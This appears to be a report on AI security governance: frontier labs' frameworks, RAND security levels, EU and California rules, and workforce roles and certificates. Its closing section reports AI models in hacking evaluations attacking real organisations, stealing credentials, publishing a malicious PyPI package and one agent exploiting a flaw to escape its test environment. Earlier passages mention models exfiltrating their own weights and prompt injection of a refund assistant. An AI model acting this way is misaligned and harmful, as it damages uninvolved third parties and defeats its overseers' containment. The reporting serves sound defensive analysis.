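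RAND has since applied the same approach to the techniques that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to steal these techniques and sets out five further security levels. The techniques are harder to protect than weights, because a valuable one might take only a minute to explain in conversation. Copying weights can take much longer. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing.

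Engineers can do a lot to secure a file, but protecting know-how depends more on whom the company hires, who attends which meetings and what people write in shared documents. RAND describes the newer framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive. A company can use it to work out what protection it needs against a given attacker, but its leaders still have to decide which attackers to plan for.

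### Three companies' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for making that decision. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

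| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger security? | Capability thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research | A "High" rating before release, or "Critical" during development | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate corporate governance body" |
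| Who can overrule? | The board; in some cases the board and an independent trust must approve first | The board, whose safety committee oversees decisions | Unclear from that description |
| What can outsiders check? | Redacted risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Reports on models, and some outside testing and audits | Safety reports and model cards |

### What triggers stronger security

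Frontier AI companies base their defences mainly on what their own models can do, whereas the shop would tighten its defences if it saw more fraud. The companies don't wait for the first theft because by then it would be too late.

OpenAI's system was seriously tested in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its coming model, Astra. A model gets that rating in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI strengthened the protection of the model's weights, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI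 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI was sensible to act before the rating was certain, because waiting for proof would have left the model with weaker defences for those weeks. eWeek also reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, which suggests that the episode exposed weaknesses in the rules.

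Anthropic's policy recommends stronger security for the industry than the company itself commits to. One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but its own commitment is to protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. In May 2025 the company changed that standard so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, although placing a spy on the staff is one of the more obvious ways for a government to get a model's weights.

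According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

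This argument seems weaker for theft than for other risks, because the leading developer's model has no equal elsewhere and protecting it helps whatever competitors do. Security does achieve less when a rival's equally good model is easy to steal. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses company policies, Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

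Google DeepMind's framework also borrows RAND's idea of numbered security levels. Version 3.1 added a "Security Level 2+", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, counts among the main improvements. RAND's scale has five levels and no 2+, so readers who know only that scale can't tell which attackers Security Level 2+ is meant to stop.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

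At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The officer also reviews major contracts and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Requiring two people is better than leaving the decision to one, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. The officer is a real check on the chief executive only if they can refuse to sign, rather than just object.

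OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Neither company's published rules give the CISO a veto, although OpenAI's CISO is one of several people who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

In both companies, the people who accept the residual risk are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The shop avoided this conflict by giving the decision to someone other than the head of customer service, who wanted the assistant. A frontier company can't easily do the same, because the decision is too large for anyone below the chief executive to make. Independent challenge therefore has to come from the board or from outside the company.

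Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. A stronger check makes sense here because almost any company in a race could use that argument to justify almost anything. However, the policy doesn't assign anyone independent to decide when the argument plays a "major role".

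OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't state whether those directors could stop a launch that the American parent company wanted. If they could ask questions but not delay a launch, they would be accountable for risks without having enough power to control them.

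According to ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before a model becomes generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. ConductAtlas doesn't identify who sits on that body or who could overrule it. The independent analysis calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

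### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily check how well a company protects its model weights, because publishing a full description of its security would help thieves. Some secrecy is reasonable, and the practical answer is to let independent reviewers see the details and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic partly does this. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, discloses where it has removed material, and shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must arrange an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions remove important information. The trust can also demand a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

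Below that threshold, a review is optional unless the trust asks for one. About once a year, an outside party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. A company could pass this check with weak defences, just as it could hold an ISO certificate while its refund assistant follows every hidden instruction.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. This could be more useful than another report, because someone inside the company can compare its written rules with what people do.

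OpenAI lists its security measures, including encryption, approval by more than one person and limits on outgoing traffic. It also undergoes outside audits and has ISO/IEC 27001 certification. But OpenAI doesn't specify in this list which attackers the measures should stop, so readers can't place the company on RAND's scale. It says outside experts "may" contribute to risk assessments, which doesn't commit it to using them. Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports. These reports contain much more information about what a model can do than about whether someone could steal it.

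### What the EU code and SB 53 require

Two sets of rules now make parts of this less voluntary. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models if they sign it. All three companies have signed. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that companies can adapt, based mainly on this chapter.

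Commitment 6 requires a developer to set a security goal that identifies the attackers its security measures should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do. The minimum is therefore close to RAND's third level, and a developer whose model would interest a government has to aim higher.

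The developer must then protect the weights wherever it stores or uses them, limit access, guard against insiders and have people test the defences. The code counts models as insiders, and covers a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the company's work. OpenAI likewise lists the isolation of running models under insider threats, beside staff screening. The duty under the code lasts until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them. A model that is less capable than one anybody can already download is exempt, which makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal it.

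Commitment 8 sets out who within the company should hold the four responsibilities described earlier. Oversight belongs with the board or a similar independent body, and ownership belongs with executives. At least one executive who does not also run research or product development must support and monitor the risk work. Assurance might go to the head of internal audit.

That rule about the monitoring executive is the most useful part, because it prevents a developer from making its head of research the only judge of whether the research is safe. But the rule restricts the person who monitors, and the executives who own the risk can still disagree and go ahead.

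California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" includes the weights of a model that customers use through an interface, because those customers never receive the file. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure the company carries out its processes.

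SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for following their own frameworks, but it doesn't set a security level, so a developer could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes a false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for these companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The damage to its reputation would probably cost more than the fine.

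The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, and to brief directors and officers on those reports every quarter. These requirements may do more for security than the published framework, because an engineer who knows that a supposedly secure server is exposed can get that information to the board even if a manager doesn't want to hear it.

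### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The main reason for the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment here means how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

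The start of pretraining is a good moment for such a delay, because the weights exist from the first day of training and become more valuable as training continues. If the developer waits until release to finish its security work, a thief has months to steal the model before any customer uses it.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

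Security work is engineering, but engineers usually can't give themselves six extra weeks or a hundred colleagues. Someone with authority over the training schedule had to approve those. The shop's engineers were in the same position when they asked for a cap on refunds and the sales director refused.

Amodei said that no incident, actual or suspected, had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI's pause in August followed both an incident and the possible Critical rating, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Anthropic's decision looks more like a judgement by its leaders than the result of a threshold. Its policy allows for this, since the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. That flexibility helps when leaders are cautious, but the policy would not clearly forbid the same leaders from deciding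 next year that a delay was unnecessary.

The delay may have hurt the company less than expected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose on the news, while it faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. A sceptic could see the delay as good publicity. Amodei would reply that six weeks is a long delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

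However, it may not give the world much extra time. Starting one company's training run late slows AI research much less than a six-week halt would, and competitors keep working in the meantime.

The security benefit could still be large, because a single theft would give the model to someone with no safeguards. The extra work may have raised Anthropic's defences from a level that stops criminals to one that stops most state agencies. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it did without knowing which attackers the new standard has to stop, and who can postpone training again if the defences aren't ready in January.

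## What do AI security practitioners need to know?

Anthropic could move more than 100 technical employees to safety projects because it already employed them. The shop with the refund assistant has one security specialist and may have to hire or train another. It could advertise for someone who attacks language models professionally, or for someone who can estimate losses and persuade a finance director to cap refunds, but few applicants are likely to be good at both.

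Many employers are short of these skills. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a survey by ISC2, an association that certifies security staff. In 2025, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% in 2024. AI was the most common need, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36% and risk assessment at 29%. But a need for AI skills could mean protecting AI systems or using AI tools for defence, and someone can be good at one without knowing much about the other.

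### The NICE Framework

Employers, teachers and exam companies need common terms to agree on what a practitioner should know. In the US, the NICE Framework, maintained by the NICE programme office at NIST, provides them. NIST's *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* describes the framework as a "common language" for cybersecurity work and what learners can do.

The framework consists of more than 2,200 short statements about the tasks people do and the knowledge and skills they need. One task statement is "Develop cybersecurity success metrics". Knowledge statements cover subjects such as privacy laws, and skill statements cover abilities such as judging whether a supplier is trustworthy.

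NIST groups these statements in two ways. A work role combines tasks with the knowledge and skills they require, much like a job description. A competency area collects the knowledge and skills for one subject, without tasks. According to CISA's *NICE Framework Competency Areas*, people can use these areas to plan a career, find gaps in their training or show what they can do. The eleven areas include cryptography, cloud security and AI security.

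In this vocabulary, AI security is a subject rather than a job. *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework* (Prebil, 2024) gives systems testing, research and privacy compliance as examples of work that might draw on it. That fits the organisational view of AI security, since the people who make the important decisions about the refund assistant work in several departments. However, an employer who wants a specialist has no ready-made role to copy, and a company could conclude that everyone needs to know only a little about AI security.

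### Two descriptions of the same subject

NIST created the AI Security area in March 2024 with only a title and a description. Under the original description, a learner should be able to secure AI against cyberattacks, make sure it is "adequately contained where it is used", and reduce the threat from AI that is malicious or has malicious users. At the shop, this would mean stopping strangers' emails from controlling the assistant, limiting the tools it can use, and preparing staff for phishing messages written with AI.

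NIST replaced that description on 3 December 2025. In its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), the area covers the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks".

The new wording helps defenders compare designs properly, because it leads them to consider benefits as well as attacks. A defender who thinks only about attacks will choose the strictest design available, even if it leaves half of the shop's customers without an answer.

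But the new description doesn't include an attacker, and it would fit a careful head of customer service as well as a security engineer. Unfortunately, it also omits containment, which limits what a fooled model can do and is the most dependable defence.

The change seems deliberate. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* explains that the area is meant to contain "a broad, basic set" of statements, with more specific ones in the work roles. NIST plans to add content to those roles on the strategic and legal effects of AI, protecting AI systems, and using AI for defence. Neither of the next two releases, in December 2025 and April 2026, included a new role for AI security, so the specialist content is still mostly missing.

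Both descriptions are still in use. CISA's online tool uses the older version of the framework, and NIST lets employers keep using old versions. A course on "the NICE AI Security competency area" could therefore teach how to contain an agent, or it could teach staff to use a chatbot sensibly, so a buyer should ask which version the course follows.

### Ninety statements

The December release also included the area's first list of statements, with 70 on knowledge (31 of them new) and 20 on skills (seven of them new). NIST had published a draft in June 2025 and accepted comments until 17 July.

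By subtraction, 52 of the 90 statements already existed elsewhere in the framework. This somewhat supports the view that AI security is mostly ordinary cybersecurity with additions. But the 38 new statements are a substantial addition, and the count doesn't measure how hard each statement is to learn. For example, one new statement about testing a model against attacks could take longer to master than ten old ones about networks.

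The list also contains more than three times as many knowledge statements as skills. A multiple-choice exam can check whether someone knows what prompt injection is, but it takes a practical test to find out whether they can carry out or stop a prompt injection attack.

NIST names four main sources for the area: its own AI RMF, a scholarship initiative run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US defence department's workforce framework, and a university curriculum project called CyberAI. It hasn't shown which statements came from which source. NIST provides the wording in data files and only totals in its summary of the release, so the count below covers the defence framework's list for one AI role instead. NIST's own 90 statements may divide differently.

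### What the defence department expects

The Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War (DoW), built its cyber workforce framework from the original NICE Framework and some military training standards, according to the DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. Isnor (2026) reports in *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* that the framework had 76 work roles in June 2026. Eleven of them concern data and AI.

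The role closest to AI risk management is the AI Risk & Ethics Specialist, who educates people involved in developing AI and assesses its technical and social risks from purchase or design through to use. DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* lists 47 core statements that everyone in the role should meet and three more that only some positions need.

The table sorts the core statements. A person could meet a "technical" statement by studying or testing systems. "Risk and governance" statements cover law, policy, ethics, assigning duties and communicating about risk. "Mixed" statements need both. The numbers are DoD's labels.

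| Type | Technical | Risk and governance | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (17) | 0 | 9: 963A, 5854, 5856, 5860, 5863, 5878, 5879, 5881, 5896 | 8: 537A, 765B, 1000B, 5873, 5889, 5893, 5900, 5904 |
| Knowledge (23) | 14: 22, 952, 1158, 1159, 6311, 6935, 6938, 7003, 7021, 7024, 7034, 7038, 7045, 7048 | 5: 108, 1157, 7020, 7036, 7040 | 4: 6900, 7041, 7051, 7052 |
| Skills (7) | 2: 7065, 7075 | 0 | 5: 7056, 7064, 7067, 7068, 7069 |
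| **Total (47)** | **16** | **14** | **17** |

The totals are almost even, but the split varies by row. Most of the knowledge is technical, such as machine learning theory (6311), while none of the tasks is purely technical. The specialist has to understand how AI works to judge it, document it and explain it to others. Some of the sorting is debatable, and a role with "risk and ethics" in its title naturally includes a lot of governance, so the count doesn't describe the whole field.

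Task 765B requires both kinds of knowledge. The specialist reviews the security of an AI system's architecture, identifies gaps and writes a plan for dealing with them. At the shop, they would trace where a customer's email can go, notice that the model reading it can also call the refund function, and propose moving that function to a separate component. Reviewing the architecture and identifying the gaps require technical knowledge. The plan also needs an owner, a deadline and somebody who can make the payments team do the work.

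Several tasks have close counterparts in the AI RMF:

| DoD task | Similar provision in the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| 5881: make sure that people know their duties in managing risk | GOVERN 2, on documenting roles |
| 5873: choose methods and metrics for measuring AI risks | MEASURE 1, on selecting methods and metrics |
| 5878: see that AI risks are prioritised, then mitigated, shared, transferred or accepted | MANAGE 1, on prioritising risks and responding to them |

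These are common ideas in risk management, so the similarities don't prove that DoD took them from NIST. In the last row, the AI RMF includes avoiding a risk among the possible responses, but task 5878 leaves it out. A specialist who learned the job from the DoD list might not think to suggest removing the refund function.

### Builders who needn't know about attacks

DoD's *7003* also assigns knowledge of AI security risks and possible remedies to five roles. This knowledge is core for the four roles that support users of AI, lead AI strategy, assess AI risks or test AI, but only additional for the AI/ML Specialist, who designs and develops the systems.

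DoD's *AI/ML Specialist* role includes general risk management in its core knowledge, along with algorithms, mathematics and programming. So a DoD engineer who builds AI must know how organisations assess risk, but may not have to know how attackers manipulate a model.

It seems better to separate the refund function from the model that reads email when an engineer first draws the design, because the change is easiest then. A reviewer who finds the problem later has to persuade a team to rebuild something that already works.

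Independent reviewers are useful because they can catch what builders miss, but relying on them assumes that there are enough of them and that they see every change. DoD's *765B* makes architecture security reviews a core task for the risk and ethics specialist but only an additional one for AI testers. In an office without that specialist, testers might not be expected to do the review, and builders might not know it is needed.

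Nobody will know for some time how many people meet these standards, because Isnor's tentative schedule has the armed services first reporting on the qualifications of their data and AI staff in January 2028. The roles already affect hiring, though. USAJOBS, the US government's job site, has advertised for an AI Risk & Ethics Specialist at intermediate level. Applicants couldn't substitute education for specialised experience. That rule is sensible because the job consists largely of judgement, but it makes a first job in the field harder to get.

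### Suppliers and risk managers

The refund assistant depends on a rented model, and the person who buys that model may never have worked in security. In April 2026, NIST added a work role that could help. Its *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) describes a specialist who identifies risks in technology supply chains, protects against them, responds to incidents and advises colleagues. It includes 35 newly written statements for this role.

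The role covers technology in general, so someone could be good at it and still miss problems particular to AI. They would probably ask the model's publisher for an audit report and check the file's signature, but they might not know that a genuine signature doesn't rule out poisoned training data. An employer who rents or downloads models should therefore combine the role with parts of the AI Security area.

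NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Component Updates For Public Comment* (2025) had also proposed a general risk management role. NIST took comments until 2 February 2026, but left the role out of the April release. Organisations can still write their own job description for someone to maintain their risk register. The omission matters more for AI security courses that follow the framework, because they have no agreed description of the person who turns test results into a risk register entry that leaders can act on.

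Some of NIST's smaller edits show how hard it is to describe management skills. In April it deleted "Skill in allocating resources" as overly broad. The phrase could indeed apply to almost any manager, but deciding whether to spend $40,000 on approving refunds is part of securing the assistant, and it can be taught. NIST handled another vague statement better, changing "Skill in creating policies" to specify policies that reflect legal, regulatory and organisational requirements, so that teachers have something specific to test.

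### What universities teach

*CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, is one of NIST's sources and describes in more detail what a specialist might study. The curriculum project has two programmes for US colleges. AICyber teaches students to use AI in cybersecurity, and SecureAI teaches them to protect AI systems. More than 200 people contributed, and the project went from first drafts to a live release in under five months, partly by using AI assistants to draft learning outcomes.

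Every SecureAI student learns the basics of cybersecurity, machine learning, and AI governance, law and ethics. The core units include deep learning, securing the AI lifecycle, and adversarial learning, which covers attacks on models. The unit on AI risk management is optional, and students can take one on selecting and evaluating models instead. A graduate might therefore know how to poison a training set without having studied how a company decides which risks to accept.

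That is a defensible choice for a technical degree. The mathematics behind these attacks is hard to learn at work, whereas a new employee can learn a company's risk process from the people who run it. The employer then has to teach that process.

Few of these graduates will be available soon. By July 2026, ten institutions had a validated AICyber programme and only three had a validated SecureAI programme. One university had both. Kaza and colleagues cite the cost of laboratory work and a shortage of teachers who know both fields. For the shop, training an existing engineer may be more realistic than waiting for a specialist.

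### What the certificates test

Certificates are the quickest way to show an employer some knowledge of AI security, and several organisations now sell them. ISACA's AAISM (Advanced in AI Security Management) is for experienced managers, who must already hold a senior security certificate from ISACA or ISC2. CompTIA's SecAI+ is for people who do hands-on security work. The weights in their exam outlines show how different the two are:

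| Subject | AAISM | SecAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 62% (31% governance and programme management, 31% risk management) | 19% |
| How AI works and how to protect it | 38% | 57% (17% basic concepts, 40% securing AI systems) |
| Using AI for security work | No separate topic | 24% |

Governance would carry only a quarter of the weight in the SecAI+ exam even if the questions on using AI for defence were removed. SecAI+ would be more useful to an engineer who has to connect the assistant to the payment system, and AAISM to a CISO who has to explain the risk to the finance director. Neither covers both jobs in depth, so an employer who advertises for "AAISM or SecAI+" probably hasn't decided what the job is.

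The AAISM exam is all multiple choice, while the SecAI+ exam also includes some simulated tasks. A short simulation is better evidence of skill than a question about definitions, but it can't show whether someone would find a new way to steal refunds from an unfamiliar system.

EXIN, a Dutch exam institute, offers a certificate based on the OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI threats and the controls against them. The guide starts from attacks, separating those that use a system's inputs from those that target its development or the computers it runs on. Engineers can study it for free before deciding whether the exam is worth paying for.

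ISC2 (2026) has instead worked AI into its existing certificates. Its guidance maps AI topics across all nine of its exams, covering more than 50 subject areas and 200 tasks. This suits a security manager who needs to know how AI affects ordinary work, such as controlling access. But these certificates give an employer less information about how deeply a candidate understands AI, because a candidate could presumably pass with weak answers on AI and strong answers on everything else.

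All of these organisations have an interest in persuading people that they need a qualification. CompTIA sells a solution to a problem its own articles describe, and the survey that puts AI at the top of the skills list comes from ISC2. *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives*, in a copy a user posted on the study website Knowt, states that CompTIA develops its exams through expert workshops and industry-wide surveys. That process should produce an exam that matches what employers think they need. But the subject changes quickly, so employers may well be wrong, and the exam would then repeat their mistakes.

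### Training that rules require

Some people have to learn about these risks whether or not they want a certificate. The main duties in the EU and the UK's voluntary equivalent are:

| Rule | Who needs training | What it should achieve | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 20 | Members of management bodies | Enough knowledge to identify risks and judge the organisation's security measures | Binding through national law |
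| NIS2, Article 21 | Staff | Basic security habits and cybersecurity training | Binding through national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2024 text) | Staff and others who operate AI systems for a provider or deployer | "Sufficient" AI literacy for their background and the system's use | Applied from February 2025, but see below |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Competence to oversee the system | From December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
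| UK Code, Principle 1 | All staff, with more for developers | Awareness of AI threats, suited to each role, and secure development methods for AI | Voluntary |

NIS2 is the only one of these that specifically requires directors to take security training. The training is meant to help them identify risks, but the provisions don't mention AI, so a hospital's board could take a course covering only passwords and phishing and claim to have complied. If an AI assistant that reads patients' messages later leaked them, the board would find it hard to defend a course that had ignored the assistant.

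AI literacy under Article 4 of the AI Act includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harm, but the article doesn't mention attackers. A company could teach staff that chatbots make mistakes without warning them that a customer's email may contain instructions meant for the chatbot. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with one for governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so companies should check the amended Act rather than rely on the 2024 text.

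The UK Code is the most useful of the three for planning a course. It calls for AI security content in the organisation's security training, regular updates as threats change, and training that fits each person's job. It also specifically calls for developers to learn secure coding and design for AI. On this point the Code is better than DoD's list, which makes knowledge of AI attacks optional for people who build AI systems.

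At the shop, job-specific training might take an hour for the staff who approve large refunds. They would compare a real complaint with a manipulated one, and practise refusing the second even when they read in the assistant's summary that management has agreed. The payments engineers would need several days, including time to attack a test copy of the assistant. Showing both groups the same annual video would be cheaper, but it probably wouldn't teach either group what it needs to know.

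### Breadth or depth?

*Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analyses US job postings for privacy staff, a related profession that increasingly deals with AI. Employers wanted a combination of legal, technical and interpersonal knowledge, and about a quarter of the postings fell under security topics such as compliance or responding to breaches. Employers can easily add requirements to an advertisement, so the postings show what they would like, not what the people they hire can do.

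There is a good argument for broad knowledge, because separate teams often see only their own part of an attack, and someone who understands a little of each team's work can connect those parts. AI tools may also be making judgement a larger part of security work. In a 2026 ISC2 survey that NIST presents, 65% of respondents said they were spending more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on an AI system's recommendations. An expert in one type of attack may be no better at making those decisions than anyone else.

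The argument for depth is that a practitioner with only broad knowledge can recognise a known problem but will often miss a new one. The developers who let Claude Code run the ping command without approval presumably understood the general danger of leaking data. They needed someone who knew that a network test could leak a secret, which a governance course would not have taught.

A team should include both an engineer and a risk manager, with enough shared knowledge that the engineer can follow a discussion of risk tolerance and the risk manager can tell when a technical answer is evasive. A company that can afford only one person should probably hire someone with broad knowledge and contract out the specialist technical work. An outside tester can attack the company's AI assistant for two weeks and leave a useful report, but it takes months to learn which refunds matter, who owns the payment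 system and which customers will tolerate a delay, and that knowledge is of little use elsewhere.

However, the shop may add a tool a month after the testers leave, and the permanent employee must know enough to recognise that the change matters and call them back. A company whose main product is an AI agent, or which trains its own models, needs deep specialists on its staff.

### The engineer, the CISO and the board member

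The engineer needs to know how outside text reaches the model, what each tool can do if the model acts against its owner's interests, and how to enforce limits in ordinary software. They should be able to write attack tests that run whenever the system changes. They also need to know who in the company accepts risks, so that if a request for a limit is refused, they can refer it to that person instead of dropping it.

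An interviewer could test most of this in half an hour by showing the applicant a diagram of the refund assistant and asking how they would steal $50,000 from the shop, then which single change would most reduce the amount they could steal. A strong applicant will suggest removing the refund function from the model that reads email, or capping refunds in the payment system. A weaker applicant will only rewrite the system prompt to forbid theft.

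A CISO needs to know why a filter that stops 99% of past attacks may stop far fewer next year, but doesn't need the mathematics of adversarial learning. They also need to know how to read a red-team report, checking who did the testing, how long the testers had, and whether they adapted their attacks to the defences. The CISO then has to turn that report into an estimate of losses, with a range that reflects the uncertainty, that a finance director can use without knowing how language models work. In DoD's framework, an AI leadership role combines advising senior management on risk and security posture with overseeing the AI budget, staffing and contracts. That is a good combination for a CISO too, because advice has more influence when the adviser can fund the remedy.

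Board members need the least technical knowledge, but they can't delegate all of it. They should know that no product removes the risk of prompt injection, that no certificate or framework sets the company's risk tolerance on their behalf, and that an AI system's permissions largely determine how much harm it can do. They would learn this better from an hour with the CISO, going through worst-case figures for the company's own systems, than from a general course on AI. Afterwards, a director should be able to ask how much the refund assistant could pay out in one night before anybody noticed, and to recognise that "we follow the NIST framework" doesn't answer the question.

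## Does organisational risk management make AI systems more secure?

If a director asks how much the refund assistant could pay out in one night, the shop may well set a lower limit. But finding out whether companies with such directors suffer fewer successful attacks requires comparing them with other companies.

The best comparison would be an experiment that randomly split several hundred shops with similar assistants into two equal groups. One group would name an owner for every risk, keep a risk register and repeat their attack tests after each change, while the other carried on as before. After a year, researchers would count the refunds triggered by injected instructions in each group, using payment records rather than the shops' own reports.

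If one shop in ten normally suffers a successful injection each year and the new practices halve that rate, the experiment would need about 870 shops for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody seems to have run such a large experiment, so the available evidence is weaker and consists of investigations of single incidents, surveys of breaches, and older research on ordinary cybersecurity.

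### The models that attacked real companies

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model attacks an imitation company network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The security company Irregular had built these exercises. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

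In the most harmful case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

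Anthropic first blamed the set-up more than the models, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 9 September, it had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

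The models' behaviour was one cause, but Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic's risk management was not weak by ordinary standards. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had started a company-wide security push in early April, which took priority over research where necessary and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The push had far more money and senior support than any shop could manage, but it still missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments, where the models got onto the internet.

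More technical skill without more authority would probably not have prevented this, because it takes very little skill to check whether a machine can reach the internet. More authority would probably not have helped either, since engineers at both companies could presumably have run the check without asking anyone. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The test of whether more skill or authority would have helped therefore misses cases where a team has enough of both to make a check but doesn't make it because nobody has been assigned to.

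The remedy for that is a small organisational change. Anthropic now asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access.

Similar incidents elsewhere had different causes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to get online, then spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach Hugging Face. More skill might have helped, because someone could have found the flaw before the agent did.

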